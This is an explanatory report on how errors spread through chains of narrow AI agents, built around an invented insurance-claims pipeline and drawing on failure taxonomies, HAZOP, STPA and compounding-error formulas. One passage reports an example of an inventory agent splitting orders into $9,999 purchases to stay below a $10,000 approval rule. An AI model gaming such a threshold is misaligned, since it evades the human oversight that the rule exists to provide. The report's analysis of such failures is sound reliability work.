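# Error propagation and accountability in layered pipelines of narrow AI agents

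## What a layered pipeline of narrow agents is

A layered pipeline of narrow agents is a chain of AI programs that share one job. Each program handles one kind of subtask and passes its result to the next, which builds on it. The German insurer Allianz has used such a chain in Australia since July 2025 to process claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, a planner agent starts the work while a cyber agent monitors data security. A coverage agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food, a weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then summarises all these decisions for a human employee, who receives the claim in under five minutes and decides whether to pay it.

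In this report, an *agent* is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that has a task and can call tools, such as a database search, or pass work on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses a narrower definition. It counts a system as an agent only if it repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the result, and it classes a fixed sequence of model calls without that loop as a workflow. The broader definition suits the study of errors better because mistakes also cascade through workflows, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

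A *narrow agent* does one kind of subtask, even if the model behind it can do more. A weather agent could run on a model that also drafts contracts and debugs code, so long as its instructions and tools confine it to the weather. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The agents under it generally cannot see the full task, so a bad division affects all of their work. A *hand-off* is the point where one agent's output or instruction becomes another's input. A *checkpoint* is any point where a program, an agent or a person can stop the work, correct it or send it back. Examples include the Allianz employee who decides on payment and a line of code that rejects a claim form with no policy number.

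A *local error* is a wrong output from one agent, judged against the input it received. A *system failure* is a wrong result at the end of the chain, judged against what the customer or the business needed. Local errors often lead to system failures. In an invented case from the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K, and a procurement agent then orders raw materials for 105,000 units at rush prices. *Error propagation* is this spread of a mistake from one stage into the work of later ones.

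An agent can make an error without the pipeline failing, as when a later stage catches the misread chart. The pipeline can also fail even though each agent did something defensible. The 2026 framework has a small example, also invented, in which a contractor asks an office chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot relays the request accurately, but the request does not mention a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. It is arguable whether that guess counts as an error, since nothing in the request contradicted it. The trouble started with a *specification gap*, a case that the instructions do not settle, so the agent guesses. Testing each agent on its own would probably not have found the gap.

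### Why builders divide the work

Splitting a task across a chain of agents needs a reason. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build these systems, relays the advice to first try a single model call, with some retrieved documents and a few examples, and see whether that is enough.

Cost is one reason to divide work among narrow agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had put agents to work. One team sends simple subtasks to small, cheap models and keeps a powerful model for the hard reasoning. But teams whose agents save the time of doctors or senior engineers said the cost of running models was negligible compared with those salaries. The saving presumably matters more for work such as small insurance claims, where the volume is high and each case is worth little.

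Another reason for using narrow agents is to limit context, the text a model works from when it produces an answer. As the context fills up, agents may lose track of earlier instructions or drift from their role. A coverage agent that sees only the policy and a short statement of the loss has less to keep track of, but it also has less information to help it detect an error in the statement. This trade-off recurs throughout pipeline design.

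Builders also want parts they can replace. Allianz hopes to adapt its agents to travel delays and simple car claims without starting over. In practice, parts are less interchangeable than that suggests. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests become tailored to a particular model's behavior, so switching to a newer and better model can break a working system. Some teams therefore keep old models running alongside new ones.

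Another reason to divide a job among narrow agents is the hope that each part will be easier to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats verifiability, the difficulty and cost of validating a result, as a basic property of any delegated task. A program can check a formal proof, but open-ended research requires expensive human attention or a great deal of trust. Dividing a job can separate the parts that are easy to check from the rest. For instance, an agent can look up whether a policy was in force on the night of the storm, but not whether a builder's price for a new roof is fair. Some designers divide jobs into very small steps for this reason.

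A pipeline can be hard to check even when each of its parts can be checked. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* gives the example of Claude Research, a research system from the AI company Anthropic. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a bad choice of sources or failing tools until they added a way to trace each run.

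The idea is older than language-model agents. One origin is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a pool of task-focused services in which high-level services use narrower ones, as an alternative to picturing very advanced AI as a single, all-purpose mind with its own goals. General ability would come from coordinating the services and developing new ones when needed. Much of the case rests on ordinary software engineering, where people keep complex systems comprehensible and maintainable by splitting big functions into smaller ones with defined interfaces. Drexler also expected that having some services criticise what others propose would improve safety.

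Drexler hoped that people could understand a system whose parts have known jobs, and that a critic would catch a proposer's mistakes. He was writing about superintelligence, but both hopes also apply to a claims department. The second is less secure today because Drexler had in mind services that are substantially distinct computational systems, while builders now often create narrow agents by giving one general model several sets of instructions. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 41% of the deployed systems use a single model throughout, though that figure is based on only 22 answers. A critic that shares a model with the agent it reviews may miss the same errors.

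### How builders put pipelines together now

The systems that reach real users are less autonomous than the word "agent" suggests. In 16 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied between April and November 2025, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then searches for risks. Some pipelines have more than 20 subtasks. In the team's survey of practitioners, 68% of deployed systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and nearly half run for fewer than five. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and towards projects that had already reached deployment or a pilot, and the researchers present the numbers more as a picture of practice than as fixed rates.

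Reid and colleagues found a similar pattern when they consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. Deliberate coordination among several agents was still rare outside programming. When firms did build systems in stages, often only one agent was active at a time, and a routing agent would pass the customer's whole original request to a specialist, sometimes with a structured form attached. This leaves little room for misunderstanding. Building a chain in which each agent sees only the previous agent's output is therefore a design choice, and some cautious builders already avoid it.

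Insurance seems to be moving towards longer chains of agents. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) describes a CLARA Analytics product that assigns a team of agents to a claim from the first report to the end, while human adjusters reportedly stay in control of decisions. A rival, Shift Technology, reports that its early customers automate 60% of the work, with more than 99% accuracy in assessing claims. These are the company's own figures, and "accuracy" can mean many things.

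Human involvement varies even within one company. *For People. For Pets. For Trust* explains that in Australia, Allianz sends potential rejections of spoiled-food claims to experienced handlers, and that processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars has fallen from about seven days to less than one. In German pet insurance, by contrast, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025.

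Most insurers get at least part of such a system from outside providers. The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers and found that nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. They rely heavily on these providers, either buying finished products or building on models that someone else has trained.

### An insurer's claims pipeline

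The rest of the discussion uses a constructed example that combines these features. An insurer handles home claims with five agents that run in a fixed order, so the pipeline needs no orchestrator. The insurer bought the pipeline from a vendor, which built it on another company's model. Each agent works from what the earlier stages wrote and does not go back to the customer's documents. A human claims handler approves any payment above $10,000.

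Suppose a storm damages a customer's roof. The customer sends a photograph of a builder's $18,000 quote, and the reader agent records it as $1,800.

| Stage | Job | Result in the storm claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reader agent | Extracts the facts from the claim | Storm damage, repair quote of $1,800 |
| Policy agent | Checks whether the policy covers the loss | Covered, less the $500 that the customer must bear |
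| Assessor agent | Sets the amount | $1,300 |
| Writer agent | Drafts the decision | Letter offering $1,300 |
| Reviewer agent | Approves the draft or returns it | Approved, since the letter matches the file |
| Claims handler (human) | Signs off payments above $10,000 | Never sees the case |

The local error here is the misreading, and the system failure is a customer who is $16,200 short. The misreading also bypassed the only human checkpoint, because the $10,000 limit applies to the sum the pipeline arrived at, which the misreading had pushed far below that limit.

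### Causing, being responsible, being accountable, being liable

Ask who is to blame for the $16,200 and there are at least four questions hiding in the one.

The first is about cause. The underpayment would not have happened without the reader agent's mistake. It probably would not have happened if the reviewer agent had seen the photograph, so the design of the chain is also part of the cause.

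Someone is *responsible* if it was their job to make sure that things went right. Suppose the vendor had told one of its engineers to test the reader agent on photographed quotes, and she skipped the blurry ones. She is responsible for that gap in testing, even though she never handled this claim.

A person is *accountable* if they have a duty to explain their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. At the insurer, the accountable person could be the head of claims, who put the pipeline into service, set the $10,000 limit, and now has to justify both decisions to the board.

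*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. The insurer promised to cover storm damage, so on the face of it, it owes the customer the missing money, no matter who or what misread the quote. Whether the insurer can recover any of that from the vendor, or the vendor from the model's developer, depends on their contracts and the law.

So the four questions have four different answers, and the agent appears only in the first. Reid and colleagues note that neither dismissal nor liability can deter an agent. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that whoever delegates a task has to assign authority and responsibility as well as divide the work. Splitting a claim among five agents divides the work, but someone still has to assign authority and responsibility,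 in this case across three companies. With so many contributors, it becomes hard to hold any one of them to account (the "problem of many hands").

Companies often try to settle who is responsible by putting a person at the end of the pipeline. At Allianz, an executive says of the spoiled-food pipeline, "the ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional." It is not obvious which of the four senses of responsibility that covers. A larger quote in the storm claim shows why this matters. If the builder had quoted $180,000 and the reader agent had recorded $18,000, the resulting $17,500 payment would have needed the handler's signature. With only a tidy letter and a consistent file to go on, the handler would very likely have signed. The customer would be $162,000 short, ten times as much as before, and the file would show that the handler had approved the payment.

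Anyone who designs, evaluates, or has to answer for such a pipeline therefore needs to ask whether every checkpoint in it catches errors or only spreads the responsibility for them.

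## Listing the ways a pipeline can fail

Designers need to know which errors a checkpoint should stop before they can judge it, so they should start designing a pipeline by listing the ways it can fail. They can take a list from studies of systems that have failed, or work one out from the pipeline's diagram. Using an existing list is quicker, but it misses failures specific to the pipeline.

### Failures that researchers have recorded

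Much of the research on this subject starts from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues built it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) from traces, the full logs of what agents wrote and did. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five software frameworks. They named each kind of failure as they came across it, without a list prepared in advance.

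Three annotators then labelled small batches separately, discussed their differences and revised the definitions until they agreed. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa (κ) of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is based on at most 15 traces. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. In a test against human labels, it scored κ = 0.77 and found 77% of the failures that people had marked. About one in six of the failures it reported were ones that people had not marked.

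The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
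| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (24%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

These shares come from the latest version of the paper, and earlier versions gave different ones. They add up to 100%, so the 15.7% for repeated steps is a share of all the failures found, not of all runs.

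A trace from the system-design group shows two agents working on a maths problem about ribbon and gift bows. One agent correctly replied that the problem had no solution because the length of the ribbon was missing. The other sent a stock message telling it to keep solving, and repeated it each time the first agent objected. Their instructions did not cover problems without an answer.

In a misalignment trace, a "navigator" agent worked out the cause of a bug in a code-checking tool and drafted a fix, but its message to the planner contained only the location of the code and some excerpts. The planner thanked it and began looking for a fix itself.

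The verification example is simpler. An agent had to find a forgotten ninth quiz score, given the other eight and an average of 70 for all nine. It divided by ten quizzes instead of nine and answered 130, although none of the other scores was above 100. The right answer is 60, but no agent checked the result.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. In a test on 200 maths problems, they gave the agents clearer instructions, including a verification section and a rule for problems with missing data. Accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% with the GPT-4 model. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.5%, a gain that chance could explain. With the newer GPT-4o, the split helped about as much as the clearer instructions.

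The other system, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents playing the chief executive, the programmers and so on. Clearer roles raised its success rate from 25% to 34%. The rate rose to 41% with a redesign that let work finish only after the chief technology officer agent confirmed that all reviews were satisfied. On 32 tasks, these gains amount to three and five more working programs than the original system produced, and 19 tasks still failed after the redesign. The repairs made failures less frequent across the taxonomy but did not eliminate them.

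### Six risks for agents under one organisation

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues covers systems in which one organisation controls all the agents. It describes six failure modes through invented examples and gives no counts. In *cascading reliability failures*, later agents build on one agent's lapse without questioning it, as with the bar chart that an agent misread as 105K units. In *inter-agent communication failures*, the message is misleading. For example, an engineering agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and a publicity agent then tells residents to use power as normal.

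*Monoculture collapse* occurs when several agents fail on the same input because they run on the same model or similar ones. *Conformity bias* leads agents to adopt another agent's mistake and reinforce it. Agents with a *deficient theory of mind* misjudge what other agents know or are about to do. For example, one agent orders stock to meet a craze while another raises the price by 250%, which eliminates the demand. *Mixed motive dynamics* arise when agents have conflicting goals. In the report's example, a cash-flow agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and an inventory agent starts splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999.

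MAST has no entry for monoculture collapse, and its method would make one hard to add because annotators label one trace at a time. In a single trace, a blind spot that two agents share looks like an ordinary bad check. MAST also leaves out conflicting goals, presumably because the agents in the systems studied were all working on one task. The six modes leave out many routine failures, such as repeating steps, not recognising when to stop and stopping too early, which together make up a third of the failures in MAST.

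Neither list ranks failures by how much harm they do. Neither includes the kind of failure that made the storm claim so costly, in which a wrong figure kept the case away from the only person who could have stopped it. Both lists mostly cover what happens among agents and include little about the rules for bringing in a person.

A newer list covers agents that work for different people or firms and cannot see each other's files. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) identified 20 failure modes in more than 2,500 runs, seven of which have no counterpart in MAST. In one of these seven, an agent reports that a document was "not provided" but never contacted the agent that has it. Similarly, if the reader agent in the insurer's pipeline left a builder's report out of its record, the policy agent might conclude that the customer never sent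 one.

### Whether MAST's proportions still hold

MAST's traces mostly come from agents writing small programs or solving maths problems, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. No published study appears to have repeated the count on multi-agent pipelines built with 2026 models.

The proportions also varied a good deal within the original data. On the same tasks and with the same model, a framework called MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer system-design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. An insurer has no particular reason to expect its own pipeline to match the average of seven frameworks.

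*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of MAST, and the two share some authors. It applied the MAST taxonomy to 310 runs in which a single agent diagnosed faults in computer systems, so the results are of little use for understanding hand-offs between agents. Failed runs by Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest of the three models, showed 2.6 kinds of failure on average, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest.

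Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, found incorrect checking in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 94% and 50%. The paper also presents shares for all 14 failure modes as if they described its own runs, but they match MAST's almost to the decimal place, so they are probably MAST's original figures and not a new measurement.

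How often a failure occurs is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Repeating steps is the most common failure in MAST, yet Sebin and colleagues found it in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Some of this repetition may be ordinary checking, as when an engineer watching a faulty system looks at the same reading several times.

Weak checking seems to have persisted in newer models. Shekkizhar and colleagues used models from mid-2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. Their study shows which failures occur but does not estimate how often. For now, MAST is useful as a list of failures to look for, but insurers should not use its percentages to decide where to spend money.

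### HAZOP: questioning each connection

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that a builder cannot tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 modes to expect. Chemical engineers have long had to find faults in plants that have not been built yet. In the 1960s, the British company ICI developed a method for this, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

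A HAZOP team goes through the drawings of a plant one section at a time. For each pipe, it writes down what should happen, such as a certain liquid flowing at a certain rate. It then applies a fixed set of guide words to that intention: *no* flow, *more* flow, *less* flow, something *other than* the right liquid, and so on. The team drops the combinations that make no sense. For the rest, it asks what could cause the deviation, what harm would follow, and what would reveal or stop it. The routine is deliberately tedious so that people consider cases they would otherwise skip.

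In an agent pipeline, the hand-offs take the place of the pipes. The intention for the hand-off from the reader agent to the policy agent might be to pass on, for every claim, one record of the cause of damage, the date and the full repair quote, exactly as they appear in the customer's latest documents. The table applies seven guide words to this intention and lists the most harmful results first. Unless the table mentions another claim, the examples use the storm claim, in which the customer should receive $17,500.

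| Guide word | What goes wrong | Harm | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As well as | The record includes the agent's own guess that the roof was already worn, and the policy excludes wear | Customer loses $17,500 | Perhaps nobody, since the customer would struggle to disprove it |
| Other than | The record gives the cause as flood, which the policy excludes | Customer loses $17,500 | The customer, on reading the refusal |
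| Less | $18,000 becomes $1,800 | Customer loses $16,200 | The customer, on reading the offer |
| More | In another claim, $900 becomes $9,000 | Insurer loses $8,100 | Probably nobody |
| Part of | The record omits the second page of the quote, with $4,000 of ceiling repairs | Customer loses $4,000 | The customer, if they compare the offer with the quote |
| Late | A corrected quote, $2,000 higher, arrives after the policy agent has finished | Customer loses $2,000 | The customer, probably |
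| No | No record arrives | Delay | The insurer, if it counts claims into and out of each stage |

The order changes when we also consider how likely each failure is to be noticed. The invented remark about wear stays at the top because it does the most harm and gives the customer little to argue with. The overpayment moves up to second place because a customer who receives $8,100 too much has little reason to complain, and the sum is below the $10,000 limit, so no claims handler sees it. The same misreading could recur for months. An insurer that relied on complaints to find errors would mainly find the ones that hurt customers.

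The reviewer agent would catch few of these errors, if any, because it compares the letter with the file, and in most of these cases the file is wrong. Similarly, *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports from experiments that faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal.

The insurer would repeat the exercise for the other hand-offs, including the one from the customer to the reader agent. With five agents, that comes to about 40 questions, which would take a small team a day or two. MAST and the six risks can help the team think of causes. A "part of" failure, for instance, could occur because an agent withholds information or has lost part of its conversation history.

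### STPA: questioning each decision

HAZOP looks for departures from what the designers intended, but in the storm claim the $10,000 rule worked exactly as intended. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that interactions among controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which addresses this kind of accident.

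An STPA team begins with the losses it wants to prevent, such as a customer not receiving money that the insurer owes. It then draws the system as a set of controllers, which can be people, programs or agents, and notes which orders each can give and what information each gets back. For every order, or *control action*, the team asks when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the team works out how each unsafe case could happen.

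Withholding the action "send this claim to the handler" is unsafe when the real loss is large, as happened with the $18,000 quote. Sending the claim can also be unsafe. With the $180,000 quote, the handler's signature would only have added authority to the error. A referral is too late if it arrives after the letter has gone to the customer. Duration does not matter for a single referral, though it would for a freeze on payments during a fraud investigation.

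The team then asks why the rule would fail to refer a claim that needs it. A controller acts on the information it has about the situation, and the rule has only one number, which depends on the reader agent's record. The team can therefore require that the decision to involve a person not depend only on the figure that the person is there to check. Meeting this requirement would take a second source for the amount, independent of the reader agent.

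Both methods depend on who takes part. A team without a claims handler might not know which deductions customers tend to dispute. Neither method estimates how often a failure will happen, so the insurer would still have to run the pipeline on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Live claims are likely to be messier than test ones. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying rates measured in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger the less the test resembles real use. If the reader agent misread 1% of amounts in testing and the team chose a factor of three, the insurer would plan for 3%. The factor is a judgement, and the team should record its reasons alongside the number.

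## Calculating how errors build up along a chain

To estimate how many claims will come out wrong, an insurer needs error rates for each stage and a way to combine them, not just a list of possible failures.

### The series formula

The simplest way to calculate how errors build up is to multiply the stages' success rates. Suppose each of the five agents in the claims pipeline does its part correctly 95% of the time, and a claim comes out right only if all five do. The pipeline then gets 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of claims right. Ten such stages would get 60% right, and twenty would get 36%. Engineers call a system that fails when any one part fails a "series system", and this product is the *series formula*. The formula also works in reverse. To get 95% of claims right from five equal stages, the insurer needs each stage to be right about 99% of the time.

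The formula assumes that the stages err independently, meaning that a mistake at one stage doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors tend to cluster on hard cases. For example, several agents may get a claim wrong if it has a blurry photograph and an unusual policy. If each of the five agents fails on 5% of claims, the pipeline would get 95% right if they all failed on the same claims, and 75% right if no two ever failed on the same one. The formula's figure of 77% is near the bottom of that range, so the formula is too pessimistic when errors cluster.

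The formula also assumes that no stage corrects an earlier mistake and that every mistake ruins the result. Neither assumption is quite true of the claims pipeline. The assessor agent might notice that $18 is an absurd price for a roof, and a misspelt street name would not change the payment.

### Adding repair and harm

A more realistic formula needs two rates for each stage. The *repair rate*, r, is the share of wrong inputs that the stage turns into right outputs. The *harm rate*, h, is the share of right inputs that it turns into wrong outputs. If c is the share of claims that are right when they reach a stage, the share that are right when they leave it is:

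c(next) = c(1 − h) + (1 − c)r

The first term counts the right claims the stage leaves intact, and the second counts the wrong ones it corrects. If the repair rate is zero, the equation reduces to the series formula.

Suppose the reader agent gets 95% of claims right, and each of the four later agents has a harm rate of 0.05 and a repair rate of 0.20. Out of every 100 claims, the policy agent receives 95 right and 5 wrong. It makes 4.75 of the right ones wrong and corrects 1 of the wrong ones, which leaves 91.25 right. The number falls to 88.4 after the assessor agent, 86.3 after the writer agent, and 84.7 after the reviewer agent, which is the last in the chain.

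In a longer chain, the share of right claims, c, would level off rather than fall to zero. As wrong claims accumulate, each stage has more of them to rescue and fewer right claims to spoil. The two effects balance when c equals r/(r + h), which here is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Each stage closes a quarter of the remaining gap to that level, so a chain that started with only 60% of claims right would climb towards 80%.

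An extra stage therefore raises accuracy only if the accuracy of the work reaching it is below that stage's balance point, r/(r + h). In this example, 86% of the claims reaching the reviewer agent are correct, which is above its balance point of 80%, so the reviewer makes the pipeline slightly less accurate. To raise accuracy, it would need a harm rate below about 3%.

Halving the harm rate and doubling the repair rate have the same effect in the long run, since either one raises the balance point to 89%. In a chain of five, halving the harm rate helps more. It leaves 91% of claims right, compared with 89% for doubling the repair rate, because most of the claims reaching each stage are still right and so can be harmed but not repaired.

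The insurer can measure both rates by giving an agent records already known to be correct or incorrect. If the agent gets 10 of 200 correct records wrong and corrects 40 of 200 incorrect ones, its measured harm rate is 5% and its repair rate is 20%, as used above. But with samples of this size, the true harm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%, and the true repair rate from 15% to 26%. If all four later agents had rates in those ranges, the share of claims that are correct after five stages could be anywhere from about 73% to 92%.

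A single repair rate also hides differences between errors. An agent can repair a mistake only if something in its input gives the mistake away. A price of $18 for a roof does, but $1,800 is a perfectly ordinary price for a repair, and no later agent sees the photograph of the quote. Suppose that 40% of new errors leave a clue and each later stage repairs half of those, while nothing repairs the other 60%. The average repair rate for new errors is still 20%, but the results are very different in a long chain:

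| Number of stages | Series formula | Every error has a 20% chance of repair | Only 40% of errors are repairable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 85% | 83% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% | 71% |
| 20 | 36% | 80% | 53% |

The 80% floor disappears because errors that nothing can repair keep accumulating. This hardly matters in a five-stage pipeline but matters a great deal in a twenty-stage one, and more so if errors become harder to detect as they move along. An insurer that tests repair rates by planting only obvious errors would miss the problem.

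### Whether errors arrive at a steady rate

Much of the evidence on how errors compound comes from single agents working on long tasks, which are like chains where one agent performs every stage.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed tests by the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, which is the series formula with minutes in place of stages. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the length of task that it completes half of the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

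Under this model, an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a human an hour would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take less than a minute. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, but he cautioned that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of task.

A constant failure rate doesn't fit the data perfectly. It implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that they are only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord has since withdrawn his hypothesis. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that the risk of failure probably falls as an agent gets further into a task.

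That conclusion may also go too far. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows mathematically that data like METR's cannot establish whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose some tasks are easy and others hard, and each has its own constant failure rate. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easy ones, so overall success falls more slowly than a single constant rate would predict. The risk then appears to decline within each task, although it is constant. Zhao also proves that a curve with a gap like METR's could come from tasks in which the risk rises.

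Agents seem to fail consistently on particular tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which an agent either always succeeded or always failed at a task in 83% of the sets. If errors were independent, this would have happened in about 60%. For an insurer, 95% accuracy may therefore mean that an agent gets certain claims wrong every time, and running it on them again would not help much.

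Zhao also tested whether a step has a fixed error rate, using chains of small sums in which each answer feeds into the next. An open model, Qwen3-8B, tried 100 problems eight times each in a 24-step version and again in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued. In a similar test with another model, gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs that got the steps common to both versions right fell by 31.5 percentage points when the problem doubled from 48 steps to 96.

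In a follow-up, most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though the model did not need the extra numbers for the early steps. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect. These are small models doing artificial work, but the result suggests that an agent's error rate on short, tidy inputs may not hold for a longer job. It also lends some support to limiting each agent's context.

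### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated models' ability to carry out a plan from their ability to devise one by giving them the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly increase the length of the tasks that a model can finish. Under the series formula, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, which rises to 693 steps at 99.9% reliability.

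They also found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models showed the effect too. Letting a model reason at length before answering reduced it.

Self-conditioning doesn't change the series formula's prediction, because in that formula the first error ruins the result. It matters when recovery is possible. After one error, an agent may have a lower repair rate and be more likely to add new errors. Passing the work to a fresh agent might stop this, although the new agent still receives the wrong result.

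*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a planted error spreads through groups of agents. In this model, each upstream agent that repeats the error gives the next agent another chance to adopt it. If an agent had a 30% chance of adopting the error after one mention, it would have a 51% chance after two separate mentions. In tests on chained workflows, the error advanced step by step from one agent to the next. In the storm claim, the record, the calculation and the letter agree only because each repeats the same misreading.

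### Predicting spread from local measurements

The repair-and-harm formula treats every output as either right or wrong. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much an error changes each message. They call their model REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

The researchers run the same question through a group of agents twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs and scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed in four respects: factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task.

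The researchers use these scores to estimate two sets of multipliers for each agent. The *input-assembly map* converts changes in the source material and in earlier agents' outputs into a change in this agent's input. The *agent-response map* converts that change into a change in the agent's output. The maps can represent one type of error leading to another, such as a factual error in the input leading to invented content in the output.

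REPA starts its prediction with the measured change at the point where the error enters. It applies the first agent's multipliers, passes the predicted output to the next agent and continues to the end. A strict chain has only one route, but if an error can reach the end by several routes, REPA multiplies along each one and adds the results. Suppose a misreading changes the reader agent's record by 0.8, and the four later agents pass on 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 of the change they receive. The final output would then change by about 0.32. The calculation resembles the series formula, but it multiplies sizes of change rather than chances of success.

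Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three models from the Qwen family in six workflows: a sequence, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh in which agents exchange messages widely. They compared REPA's ranking of the test conditions, by how strongly errors spread, with the measured ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change straight from the planted error and ignores the agents in between. Knowing how each agent responds and how the agents connect therefore helps considerably in predicting where errors will spread most.

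REPA is much weaker at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. An insurer could use REPA to decide which of two layouts deserves more scrutiny, but not to forecast how many customers it will underpay. The scores measure how much an output changes, not the probability that it is wrong.

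The measurements have weaknesses too. The researchers gave the observer information about the planted errors and told it not to treat this as evidence, so it was not fully blind. All three models come from one family. The researchers chose about 100 measurements as a practical number for stable estimates, and anyone running a pipeline that changes models every few months would have to repeat the measurements.

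The team also found that when the same false information reached every agent that used a shared input, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When it reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The reader agent's record works like a shared input because every later stage depends on it, so an insurer that can afford to improve only one agent should probably choose the reader.

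### Chains of two and three agents

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed individual factual claims through 250 two-agent chains and 250 three-agent chains. The agents answered questions on ten topics, including DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers scored each answer for hallucination, meaning content that the reference facts do not support.

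In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, which is better than the series formula predicts. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, because the agents removed some true statements along with the false ones.

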